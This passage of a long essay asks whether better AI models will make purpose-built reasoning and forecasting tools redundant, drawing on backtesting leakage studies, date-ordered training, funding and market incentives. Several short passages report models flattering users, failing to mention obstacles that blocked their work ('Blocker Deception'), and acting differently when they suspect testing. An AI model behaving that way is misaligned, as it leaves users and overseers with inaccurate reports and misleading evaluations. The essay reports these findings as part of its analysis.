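He then asks about a smaller plan, an emergency hotline between technical staff. The assistant puts the chance of a working hotline at 40%. If a working hotline would bring half the benefit of a working agreement, and the agreement's benefit counts as 1, the hotline plan has an expected benefit of 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20, compared with 0.16 for the full proposal. The ministry might therefore try the hotline first, an option that never came up in the casual conversation.

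The second answer may be wrong. If the assistant had picked a stricter set of past cases, with a 5% success rate, the same adjustments would give a 7% chance of signing. The assistant may also have invented the 40 proposals. But the colleague can ask for the list and dispute it, which he couldn't do with "promising and timely".

There is little evidence that this routine makes a strong model's forecasts more accurate. In Metaculus's spring survey of bot makers, calculating base rates explicitly was almost unrelated to score, and Metaculus reports from its other research that prompts matter less as models get stronger. A good prompt may still help a weak model a lot, since GPT-4.1 with an optimised prompt scored 6.84, about the same as the much newer GPT-5.2 on its standard setting. With a strong model, the routine is probably more useful for getting a checkable answer at all than for improving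 accuracy. Astral Codex Ten suggests a one-line version, which tells the assistant to think like a superforecaster, answer with a probability, and first rewrite the question if it is too vague to forecast.

### Putting a size on better use

In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for gains of this kind in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The "compute-equivalent gain" is how many times more training computation a plain model would need to match the improvement. The calculation has three steps:

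1. Measure how much a technique, such as better prompting or access to tools, raises a model's score.
2. Work out how quickly the scores of plain models rise with training computation.
3. Find the increase in computation that would have raised the score by the same amount.

If plain models gain 10 points for each tenfold increase in computation, a technique that adds 7 points has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^0.7, or about 5. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in computation, and some more than twentyfold, usually for a tiny fraction of the cost of training. The techniques mostly came from papers that reported them because they worked, on tasks that suited them, so an ordinary user should expect smaller gains.

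The method needs a series of models with known training costs, which companies now rarely publish. Months of progress are easier to estimate. At Metaculus's rate of 0.9 points a month, the extra reasoning in the three pairs above was worth 7.5 months of progress for GPT-5.1, 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.4 for GPT-5.2.

If the roughly nine months gained from a good forecasting scaffold added in full to the gain from more thinking, someone using a model on its standard setting would be 11 to 16 months behind the best forecasting systems. The two gains probably overlap, since a scaffold works partly by making the model think more. In July, Astral Codex Ten estimated that ordinary assistants were 9 to 12 months behind, which is consistent with some overlap. These figures don't cover the effects of flattery or missing context, because tournament questions include background and there is no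 user to please.

### Does the gap close by itself?

Anyone making the redundancy objection will reply that this gap is temporary, because companies want their assistants to be useful and can fix every cause of it.

The reply is convincing about thinking time and clever prompts. GPT-5 started choosing when to reason, and prompts matter less with stronger models. Alexander's rough estimate of the lag behind specialised systems also fell between July and November, to about six months. He sees no reason why ChatGPT and Claude shouldn't offer forecasting as a feature. FutureSearch added causal forecasts to its product in response to a draft he sent of his July essay, so such features can evidently appear quickly once somebody asks for them.

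Users' tastes may also help limit flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people rated the more sycophantic assistant slightly less useful than the ordinary one, and they preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o by a wider margin. These results give companies little reason to add flattery, but they don't give them much reason to remove what is already there, because participants didn't compare the ordinary assistant with a blunter one.

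Models improved a great deal between 2024 and late 2026, but they still flatter the user by supplying arguments for whichever side the user started on. This is the clearest failure of the objector's reply that better reasoning skills would bring better judgement.

OpenAI's latest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, have a problem much like that of the research agents that didn't tell users which files they had never opened. They took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists this under "Blocker Deception".

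In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits GPT-6.2 Astra with very high intelligence but very low wisdom. He writes that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. The post combines his own verdict with a collection of mostly negative user reactions, so it is weak evidence about judgement in general. But OpenAI's Altman partly conceded the point, saying the company still had work to do on making the models "nice to work with" and would prioritise it in upcoming releases.

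It may also get harder to tell whether the gap is closing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than its predecessor did. If a model is more candid when it suspects it is being tested, a good score will overstate how candid it is when an official uses it at work.

OpenAI added a few sentences of instructions to Codex, its coding agent, and the models then failed to report obstacles substantially less often. So they had been able to report them all along. One can read that as support for the redundancy objection, since the company found and fixed the problem in its own product. But OpenAI announced the fix for programmers. An analyst who uses the same models some other way may have to write such instructions herself, which she can do only if she knows that something is missing.

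## What do reasoning tools need that a better model does not supply?

The redundancy objection is strongest if AI will soon do research and engineering by itself. Nobody would need to build reasoning tools in advance, because governments or charities could wait, pay for the computing, and have AI build whatever tools they wanted in a few days.

This is already partly possible. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, on its own from a fairly vague prompt. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that the vast majority of people its author meets at leading AI companies now code entirely through AI systems. GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly when Epoch AI asked it to invent a training method, but most reasoning tools need ordinary engineering more than invention.

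Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* concedes most of this. Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt think that a lack of development effort has become a bigger obstacle relative to model quality since 2024. Automation would remove that obstacle, but computing power, users' trust, suitable data and ground truth would still be scarce.

Computing gets cheaper, but somebody has to choose to use it for reasoning tools, so the article recommends making the case for this to AI companies, governments and large funders now. Trust takes time to earn, however good the tool is. Some of the data and ground truth that a future builder will want depends on what people save or write down years earlier.

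### Records that someone has to make at the time

Forethought describes three ways to prepare data: collect it now, set up a way to keep collecting it, or design a process for AI to generate it. The first two especially suit early work because they run at human speed, and more AI labour may not speed them up much.

One example is records of good and bad decisions. To learn from a decision, a system needs a record of which options people considered, what they knew, what they expected and what happened. AI can look up the outcome later, but people have to write down their expectations beforehand, because they may misremember them once they know the outcome. A ministry that properly records 40 important decisions a year will have 200 after five years. Ten ministries working at the same rate could collect 200 in six months, so cooperation can save time that automation can't, though they would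 still have to wait for the outcomes.

Experts' working notes have similar value because they can include the questions the experts dropped, most of which published papers leave out. AI systems seem to be weak at choosing research questions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent repeatedly wrote complete papers without research input from people, but AI reviewers rated the papers' novelty and generality low. Forethought suggests recording researchers' internal discussions. AI companies may get such records without trying, since their staff do much of their work through AI assistants that can log it. Specialists in arms control probably leave fewer records, and there will be less human reasoning to capture once AI does most of the analysis.

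Unpublished work is also useful for testing, as in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, because agents can't have memorised the answers and can't find them online. A paper stops being suitable once it is public, and grading takes up its authors' time.

Reasoning tools need an organisation's private context, including the promises its leaders have made and the plans that have already failed. A better model can read this material faster but can't obtain it. Somebody has to keep the files and decide which of them an AI system may see, and in a government that decision could easily take longer than building the tool. This is a good reason for the organisation to start early, but a weaker reason to fund an outside project, which can't do either job.

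Automation does better at tracing claims to their sources. An agent can follow citations through public documents on request. But web pages change, and if a tool saves only a page's address, someone who checks a year later may find different text. Forethought wants reasoning tools to leave an audit trail that outsiders can inspect. Saving a copy of each page when the tool reads it would be an easy first step, and nobody can do this after the page has changed.

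### Why a model can't pretend it is 2023

Dated archives are most valuable for testing forecasts. Live tournaments give feedback so slowly that many developers test on past events instead. FutureSearch does this and reports that systems rank in much the same order on past questions as on live ones.

Testing a system on past events works only if it has no information about the outcomes, and a new model's training data covers most events worth asking about. The obvious remedy is to tell the model to use only what people knew on some earlier date.

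In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to answer 477 Metaculus questions using only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Some questions had resolved before any model's training data ended, and the rest resolved after every model's had. If the instruction had worked, the models would have scored about equally well on both sets. It closed 48% of the gap in Brier score, leaving a difference of 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for reasoning models.

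The later questions weren't much harder, since human forecasters scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. Li and colleagues also compared two models that did about equally well on questions neither had seen resolved. On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204.

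The problem rarely showed in the models' written reasoning. When asked to reason step by step, the reasoning models made no reference to later events in nearly 99% of their answers, yet they still had the larger gap. This needn't involve deceit. Training adjusts the same billions of numbers for everything a model reads, so the model has no separate store of 2024 news to ignore. That news can change how likely the model thinks a ceasefire was in 2023, even if the model never mentions it.

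The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the press covers elections and wars heavily. The weaker result on politics and geopolitics is a problem for anyone who wants to test strategic advice.

Even a partial memory distorts the score a lot. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a contaminated forecast as a mixture:

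Forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is how much of the answer has leaked into the forecast. Suppose an event happened and the forecast without leakage would have been 40%, which gives a squared error of 0.36. If w is 0.5, the forecast rises to 70% and the squared error falls by three-quarters, to 0.09.

Zhang and Stadie then trained two copies of a model on text that differed only in whether it gave the outcomes of the test questions. A single document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01. FutureSearch's system beat the best single-model agent in its test by the same amount, so a small leak could easily make the worse of two systems look better.

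However, developers can also mistake legitimate knowledge for a leak. To check for leaks, they often compare a model's scores on events before and after its training data ended. Zhang and Stadie ran a similar check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved too late for the answers to be in any model's training data. Four still failed, because a model legitimately has more information about the months close to its cutoff. This difference may explain part of DeepSeek's advantage over GPT-5.1, though DeepSeek would still have been using information from long after January 2023. With better methods, Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage, in GPT-5.5, though their tests could have missed small leaks in other models.

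They conclude that tests on past events are usable if there is a clean reference, such as a similar model whose training data ended earlier. AI companies regularly release new versions with later cutoffs, so general progress supplies some of these references without anyone planning it.

Old models are a poor substitute for the latest ones in training. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that they are weaker and their knowledge is out of date. But the latest models can answer questions about the past from memory, so practising on those questions improves neither reasoning nor search.

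### How answers leak through search

A forecasting system that can search the web has another way to learn the answer. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, took 393 resolved questions and used Google's date filter to ask for pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41% at least one page gave away the answer. DuckDuckGo did worse, at 81% and 55%. There were four main causes:

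| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Someone updated the page | A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023 |
| The page links to newer articles | A 2016 article showed a snippet about a North Korean launch in December 2023 |
| The date on the page is wrong | A page "last updated" in 2020 said that Finland joined NATO in 2023 |
| Something is missing | A timeline of US–Iran conflict up to 2025 mentioned no war, so there probably hadn't been one by 2024 |

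With pages that contained no later information, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242, barely better than always predicting 50%. With the pages that leaked the most, it scored 0.108. This difference is close to a worst case, because the researchers used only questions whose answers the search had found.

The order of search results can also leak information about later events. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a search for "wuhan" limited to articles from before the COVID-19 pandemic prominently features the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only later.

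Better software helps prevent leaks. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system with four defences: a date filter, a language model that looks for leaks in the results, date limits on its data tools, and a block on the websites that settle the question. AI will probably be able to build and improve such filters by itself before long. But filtering can also make the test too easy, as the *Pitfalls* paper also describes. If editors later corrected a misleading article, a filter removes the whole article, even though a forecaster at the time would have read the misleading version.

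A frozen archive like FutureSearch's, with tens of thousands of pages for each question, avoids most of these problems. AI can save the pages, but it has to do so before the question resolves.

### Training in date order

The most thorough solution is a capable model trained only on text written up to a certain date. In the 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggests training a model on its data in chronological order. If the developer saved a copy of the model after each year's data, one training run would produce a 2015 model, a 2016 model and so on. Researchers could ask the 2015 model about 2025 and see which kinds of reasoning work for predictions ten years ahead.

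The developer has to choose this before the run starts. If the data is in random order, even a copy saved a tenth of the way through has been trained on text from every period. Nobody can reliably remove what the model learned from the later years, so the only sure remedy is to train another one. Companies also won't risk an expensive run on an untested method, so Finnveden wants smaller trials first.

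The trials so far are fairly encouraging. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on 114 monthly releases of Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. Models trained only on each month's new text forgot much of the older text. Mixing older text back in let the models nearly match a series retrained from scratch every two years, with 2.6 times less computing. Repeating old text doesn't spoil the test, because it contains no information about the future.

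There may even be a commercial reason to train this way. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) found that small models trained in date order later learned new facts in 27% to 58% fewer steps. Those models had forgotten much about earlier years, though, and the new facts came from invented biographies. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six existing models further on text from after their cutoffs, and the models lost almost none of their general ability. A company could perhaps keep one copy with an early cutoff for research and update another for sale. But the largest of these models had 8 billion parameters, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial on a frontier model.

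Training a model on text in date order can leave it truly ignorant of later events. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes 26 models, one for each year from 1999 to 2024. In a follow-up, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), no instruction-tuned version correctly named a future president or major event. Nearly all the original models beat GPT-2 on tests of language understanding, but GPT-2 dates from 2019, and models this weak can't show much about how a frontier model should reason.

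Models with earlier cutoff dates are harder to build. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. The model can still give some details about the Second World War and the United Nations because the filter missed some later text. Scanning errors also waste computing. In one experiment, models trained on raw scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Modern AI transcribes more accurately but sometimes inserts modern facts. The developers also used Claude to grade talkie's answers during post-training, which they say inevitably gave it some modern habits.

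Better AI will probably solve the problem of scanning old newspapers, which will still be in libraries, but web pages from 2026 may not still be online in 2030. Saving dated text is therefore more urgent than deciding whether to train models on text in date order. If enough text with reliable dates survives, a rich developer could train a strong model in 2028 using only text from 2015 or earlier. It would have to pay for another large training run, though, while putting the data for an earlier run in date order might have cost very little.

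### Persuasive error

Forecasts can be checked against what happens, so Forethought expects automated research to improve forecasting without severe problems verifying the results, except over very long periods. Conceptual research is much harder to check, because progress often means drawing a better distinction, and no future event will show who was right about questions such as what would make a digital mind conscious.

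General models already make sensible judgements about many such questions, and Forethought thinks that is enough for most tools to become fairly useful. Making them very good is harder, because developers then need a way to tell better answers from worse ones. The easiest measure is whether people find an answer helpful.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that expert readers approve of 70% of a model's sound explanations and 40% of its unsound ones. Training on their approval will at first make the model's explanations sounder. Then the model starts producing a new kind of unsound explanation, built around a memorable analogy that doesn't hold. Readers approve of 80% of these, so training now favours them over sound explanations. The approval rate rises throughout, so the developers have no reason to think anything is wrong.

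In forecasting, a memorable analogy may persuade readers that a treaty is 90% likely, but a model that keeps making such forecasts without good evidence will score badly as the deadlines pass.

More computing power doesn't solve this, because a more thorough search can find more ways to please the same readers. Human judgement becomes relatively more expensive as AI takes over the rest of the work, so developers will be tempted to use AI graders. Somebody then has to check those graders, and every copy of a grader with a blind spot will miss the same mistakes. Forethought worries that errors in the first AI graders could compound as each system helps to train the next. In the worst case, people might hand the future to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreat conscious ones.

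The mechanism is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of it in conceptual research. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update showed that approval can mislead a developer, but the company withdrew the update within days. A subtle error about consciousness could last much longer, and its subtlety would also make it hard to demonstrate.

One possible remedy is a training process that developers have some reason to expect will favour true answers, such as one in which a model competes against copies of itself. Forethought thinks this is worth working on now, because models might be able to benefit from a good design before they can invent one. It is reasonable for a few theorists to try, though nobody yet knows what such a process would look like for philosophy.

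### What can wait

There is a good case for waiting on most of the work of building a tool. AI will soon write interfaces, search pipelines and leak filters faster than a charity's engineers can, and FutureSearch has already fully automated how it writes and resolves its test questions. If computing power will be the scarce input, a funder might do better to save money for it than to hire programmers today. Forethought still recommends that funders invest seriously before the tools become trivially cheap, because the order in which new abilities arrive may matter.

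Some data collection can wait too. Nobody knows exactly what the systems of 2028 will need, and a dataset that experts labelled to correct the mistakes of 2026 models may be useless by then. Raw records, such as web pages and decision memos, are a safer investment because AI can sort and label them later, as long as somebody has kept them.

The case for starting early is clearest for experiments on people. A study of how AI advice affects people's six-month forecasts takes at least six months, however many AI researchers are available to analyse the results. If the critical period lasts 12 months, at most two such studies can run in a row, and the second will finish just as the period ends.

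## Will companies build reasoning tools that earn little?

If AI can soon build most software in a few days, the supply of reasoning tools will depend mainly on who is willing to pay for them. Companies have good reason to build tools for customers who profit from being right, such as traders, but much less reason to build tools that mostly benefit people who don't pay for them. The objection's third premise, that the market's products will cover the functions that matter, therefore looks right for short-range forecasting and business research, but doubtful for public fact-checking, moral reasoning and tools that rivals would have to share.

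### Why a useful tool may not pay

Suppose a fact-checking service costs $5 million a year to run and is worth $1 a year to each of 20 million voters, so its benefit is four times its cost. Voters who never subscribe still benefit when fact-checking makes politicians more careful, so most have little reason to pay. If 1% of them subscribe at $1 a year, the service takes in $200,000 and closes. A trader who correctly forecasts an interest-rate cut doesn't have this problem, because the trader keeps the profit.

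Buyers may also be unable to tell a good tool from a bad one. In an article on how AI could change what people believe, Forethought points out that it is often hard to say what counts as good reasoning, so people may trust a tool too much or too little. An early, flawed product might then keep its users because they already trust it. A ministry makes too few comparable decisions to notice that one adviser is somewhat better than another, and a company can't charge much extra for an improvement its customers can't see.

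A third reason is that pleasing users may pay better than correcting them. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large philanthropic funder, singles out flattery in its *Request for Proposals*, a call for projects on AI forecasting and sound reasoning. It expects market forces to consistently encourage flattery, since mild flattery often leaves users more satisfied. This is probably too strong, because the users in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment slightly preferred the less flattering assistant. Forethought describes a less obvious way to reach the same result, in which a company trains its AI on something like its own profits without noticing how that biases the answers.

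Coefficient Giving expected companies to fix glaring errors, such as invented papers and court cases, because those embarrass customers. It expected many subtler errors and biases to survive because they don't hurt sales. The record so far mostly fits this prediction, since assistants still lean towards the user's side about as much as they did in 2024. OpenAI's fix for Codex is a partial exception. Failing to report an obstacle is a fairly subtle error, but OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix it, since programmers pay well and complain when their code doesn't work.

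### Who would buy what?

Sorting the functions by customer gives a rough idea of where the gaps are:

| Function | Likely buyers | Weakness in demand |
|---|---|---|
| Financial forecasting | Trading firms, hedge funds | Little, since the buyer keeps the profit |
| Coding | Almost any business that uses software | Little, since the buyer can test the result |
| Business research | Companies, consultants, law firms | Buyers can't easily see what a report left out |
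| Public fact-checking | Charities, some news organisations | Most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay |
| Advice that may tell an AI company to slow down | Regulators, insurers, perhaps the company's own board | Following the advice costs the company money |
| Moral reasoning | Few obvious ones | Nobody can check the answer, and the people it affects may not be customers |
| Tools that rivals share | Governments acting together | Each side would like the other to pay, and may distrust a tool the other chose |

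The last row covers systems that look for agreements both sides would accept, or that check whether each side is keeping its word. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt imagine AI arms inspectors that both governments could trust not to leak secrets. Part of this market might develop by itself, since two companies negotiating a merger could also use a neutral system. But companies negotiating contracts don't need to detect hidden data centres, so their demand may not produce the inspection tools that governments would need.

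No AI company seems to publish how much it spends on each row. A company's research mode, its coding agent and its work against flattery all draw on the same models and much of the same staff. There seem to be no spending totals at all for advice to slow down, moral reasoning or tools for rivals. 80,000 Hours says only that a handful of projects are building tools for better public decisions, while billions go into more capable AI agents.

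### Forecasting as a business

The best evidence against a general market failure is that investors are funding forecasting systems, and not only for trading. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026) reported in April that Sooth Labs, founded by former Meta employees, was raising about $50 million at a valuation of roughly $335 million. The company plans to help businesses forecast both geopolitical and market events.

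Smaller companies have raised money too. Mantic, whose bot came fourth in a Metaculus Cup, raised $4 million from investors including the trading firm DRW, according to Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025). KelAI raised $5 million to automate a hedge fund's entire research process, and AlleyWatch's *KelAI Raises $5M to Build an Autonomous Research Engine for Hedge Funds* (2026) says an institutional investor was already using its trading signals.

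Sooth Labs and Mantic weaken Qureshi's argument that companies have little reason to build forecasters for anything but trading. One of Mantic's example questions, in UKTN's *AI startup that predicts world events emerges from stealth* (2025), is whether Iran will close the Strait of Hormuz before 2027. A shipping company would pay for that answer, and a foreign ministry could use it too. But investors are betting on demand that mostly didn't exist as of August 2025. UKTN also reported Mantic's view that human superforecasting had yet to truly inform the strategy of large companies and governments, partly because of doubts about its reliability.

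Prediction markets offer a more direct reward, since anyone who forecasts better than the current price can make money. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that a founder of Preseen told him its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25%, though Alexander acknowledged that this could be luck. Both figures come from the companies themselves. The Preseen founder didn't expect to repeat that result, because the AI had already taken the easy profits and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest.

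*Kalshi Raised $1 Billion at a $40 Billion Valuation* (2026) reports that the company raised the money in October from investors including the trading firm Hudson River Trading and the hedge fund Balyasny. But most of this money isn't buying forecasts of anything a government needs to know. The same article attributes Kalshi's recent growth to the football World Cup, the American football season and the midterm elections. *How much is Kalshi really worth?* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the data firm PitchBook valued the company at $23 billion to $42 billion, and that the optimistic view assumed losing a Supreme Court case over sports bets would do it little harm.

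Cheap AI forecasts could still make markets on serious questions more useful. Suppose a trader could expect to make $300 by correcting the price in a market on whether a government will keep to an AI agreement. That wouldn't cover a team of human superforecasters, which costs thousands of dollars, but it would cover an AI system that charges $8 a question. Alexander expects this to allow far more questions than markets can support today. Someone still has to set up each market and put some money into it, which may be a good use of charitable funds. Markets also can't pay directly for causal forecasts, because no settlement rule can score them.

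xAI and Google DeepMind enter systems in ForecastBench, although neither is mainly a forecasting business. Every large AI company also sells a research mode. This supports the redundancy objection, since the companies with the best models are evidently willing to work on reasoning skills. Their motives matter less than whether they continue, and a good public score is useful advertising. But a company can advertise a skill only if somebody measures it, and philanthropists helped pay for the measuring. Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $100,000 towards a forecasting benchmark for language models, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute forecasting benchmark*. That project appears to have become ForecastBench. For comparison, $100,000 is 0.2% of what Sooth Labs was trying to raise.

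### Swamping and displacement

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt estimate that extra work could speed up lucrative tools by weeks or months, and neglected ones by perhaps years. These estimates assume that the market needs time to reach every good opportunity. AI is attracting a lot of money and talent because there are more worthwhile products to build than people building them, so an extra team can usually make a particular product arrive sooner.

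Even a short speed-up could matter if it changes which technology arrives first. If a system for checking compliance with an AI treaty would by default arrive in June, and the models the treaty is meant to restrain would arrive in April, then developing the system three months sooner puts it ahead of the models. The same three months would achieve little if the models weren't due until the following year.

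Forethought's appendices to the article describe several ways this effort could achieve nothing. The market may already have taken the best opportunities, it may offset a charity's spending, or cheaper AI labour may later make the charity's work trivial to reproduce.

Private investment can swamp a charity's spending. If a charity spends $1 million on a general forecasting system while private companies spend $100 million on similar systems, it contributes about 1% of the total and will probably make little difference. A charity can also displace private investment by changing what companies decide to build. Suppose a company plans to spend $5 million on a fact-checker for newspapers, but drops the plan when a charity spends $2 million on one and offers it free. Total spending falls by $3 million, and newspapers may end up with a worse tool, though they get it sooner and pay nothing.

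Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that these effects reduce what a project can achieve, but don't think they make such projects pointless. They advise choosing applications that the market neglects, and work that AI will be slow to automate, such as anything that needs people's input. A project can also try to influence what companies build instead of competing with them, by showing that a product is valuable enough to copy, and it succeeds if a company then overtakes it.

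Their ranges are guesses, and evidence is easier to find for the short end. General forecasting bots fit the short end well, since hobbyists and start-ups were building them within months of each new model. The claim that a neglected tool could come years earlier is much harder to test, because nobody can measure the time gained until a company builds the same tool.

Market neglect is also an imperfect guide to which tools are worth building. Some tools have no buyers because the people who would benefit can't be made to pay, as with the fact-checker above, but others have none because nobody would use them. A board that doesn't want to hear that it should slow down won't listen to an adviser even if the advice is free. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt partly address this by recommending work outside the AI itself to remove barriers, such as building a trusted brand, improving the interface or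 adding privacy technology. These measures would help a ministry that wants advice but can't send secret files to a commercial service, but would do little for a board that doesn't want the advice.

### What charities have paid for

Coefficient Giving's call was the largest attempt to fill the gap that has a published budget. It planned to give $8 million to $10 million in total, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years. One half of the call was for forecasting. The other was for "sound reasoning", which included tests of whether models are truthful and consistent, and tools that companies have shown less interest in:

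- fact-tracers, which follow a claim back through its sources to where it first appeared
- argument analysers, which split a text into premises and conclusions and look for mistakes
- a program that reads a debate and suggests bets the two sides could make with each other

Although private money was already arriving in forecasting, Coefficient Giving expected to fund more projects there than in the other half, because it was more confident about what it wanted from forecasting. It asked for forecasts that would guide important decisions, which trading firms may not supply, but the risks of swamping and displacement were still greatest in forecasting.

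Applications to the programme closed in early February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would support fewer projects than planned. The fund stopped operating on 30 March, although Coefficient Giving says it still makes key forecasting grants through other programmes, such as the one on advanced AI. Neither notice gives the number of projects it funded from the call, or what they have produced.

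The Future of Life Foundation instead paid people to start projects. Its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered researchers and builders stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 to develop pilot tools with help from experts over 12 weeks, from July to October 2025. The money Sooth Labs was seeking would pay for at least 1,000 of these stipends. There doesn't seem to be a public count of how many people now use the fellows' tools, which is the result that would matter most for the redundancy objection.

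Some other funding is still available. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus forecasting tournaments* records a $532,400 grant to Metaculus for tournaments between language models and people. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* invites projects on automated forecasting and open-source research assistants. EA Funds, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund that will support forecasting, among other things. EA Funds is betting that a lot of philanthropic money will soon arrive and that too few organisations exist to use it. If so, good projects may soon be in shorter supply than money.

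Others think charities have already spent too much on forecasting. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, by a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, estimates that effective altruists have put nearly $100 million into forecasting with little to show for it. The post argues that the market would have paid for forecasting platforms anyway. It also argues that if forecasts were so useful, most of the money would go to teams answering important questions, but very little does.

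The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied in the comments that its work has informed important decisions by governments and AI companies, but that much of the evidence is confidential. He also suggested comparing forecasting research with think tanks, whose influence is equally hard to measure. He has an obvious interest in the answer, and outsiders can't check the confidential evidence. The critic's argument is convincing about platforms, given how much Kalshi has raised. It is less convincing about benchmarks, which xAI and Google DeepMind have used but which have no comparable private funder.

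### Can the public borrow the traders' tools?

A tool built for profit can be cheap to use for nonprofit purposes. In July, FutureSearch gave new users $20 in free credits. At its usual price, a parliament's research service could ask 1,000 questions a year for about $8,000. A charity with $100,000 could buy 12,500 forecasts, which for most purposes would be better value than building its own forecaster.

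Access is likely to improve. In July, FutureSearch's was the only such system Alexander knew of that anyone could use, as Preseen's was in a closed trial. But he thinks little prevents larger companies from copying these start-ups. Methods also spread even when a firm has reason to keep them secret. Bridgewater, which makes its money by knowing things other investors don't, published a detailed account of how its forecaster works.

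A trading firm profits from a forecast only while others don't have it, so it will usually keep its best forecasts private. Start-ups do give some away. For example, FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* estimates a 21% chance that a new kind of AI model will beat leading language models on a real benchmark by 2028. That estimate is useful to anyone planning AI policy, but the same article also forecasts what AMI Labs will be worth at the end of 2027. Free forecasts will probably keep favouring topics that interest investors.

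Governments often lack someone to do the work before and after a forecast. An official wants to know the overall effect of a law, but no one can score a forecast of that. Somebody has to break the question into events with dates and clear outcomes, and afterwards explain the reasoning to people who have never heard of superforecasters. Coefficient Giving asked for tools to do both in its call. Such a tool could send its questions to whichever commercial system was best that month, so a small team could build it without competing with Sooth Labs. As those systems got better at forecasting, the tool would become more useful rather than obsolete.

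Fact-checking could borrow from commercial products in the same way. A research mode built for consultants can already trace a politician's statistic to its source for a small fee, so most of the remaining cost is in running it on thousands of public claims, checking the results and publishing them where people will see them. It is less certain that people would take notice. Alexander writes that every day he sees smart, technically skilled people, some of whom are building or investing in AI, post false claims that they could have corrected by briefly consulting that same AI.

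## Did earlier information technologies improve public judgement on their own?

New ways of spreading information have given people far more to read, and people have sometimes learned more as a result, but there is little evidence that these technologies alone made people's beliefs more accurate. The clearest improvements came where somebody also built a way to check claims, as weather services did by scoring their forecasts.

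If print, broadcasting, the internet and search engines improved public judgement without special effort, AI may well do the same, which strengthens the redundancy objection. But if improvement had to wait until people built institutions for that purpose, AI will probably need such institutions too, and the objection is weaker.

Better judgement can mean better access to information, more knowledge, more accurate beliefs or better decisions. A parent may have access to a vaccine's trial results, remember some of them and understand the risk correctly, yet never book the appointment. Print, broadcasting and the internet all improved access. Researchers have often measured knowledge, less often the accuracy of beliefs, and hardly ever whether the public made better decisions.

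### Printing and the witch hunts

European printers began producing books around 1450. In 1487 Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar, published *Malleus maleficarum*, in which he described witches as members of a satanic conspiracy and told judges how to investigate, interrogate and convict them. The theory was older, but it had previously circulated mostly among theologians and inquisitors. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000.

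About a quarter of 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire held at least one witch trial. On average, one new edition of the *Malleus* appeared per decade. After a decade with nearly three, the odds that a city would hold its first trial were about 30% higher than after an average decade. Trials in nearby cities and good trade connections also raised the odds.

The link with printing is weaker than it sounds. The number of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so its apparent effect could come from anything else that was changing at the time. Cities near the presses that printed the *Malleus* were no more likely to start trials than cities further away. Printers may also have been responding to existing support for persecution, although only five of the nine cities where they printed the book had any trials.

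Print also spread arguments against witch-hunting, including Friedrich Spee's attack on torture in 1631, and it let astronomers in different countries work from identical tables. But the first scientific journals appeared only in 1665, more than 200 years after the first printed books. Until people built institutions like these, print seems to have spread good and bad ideas about equally well.

### More news, but no better informed

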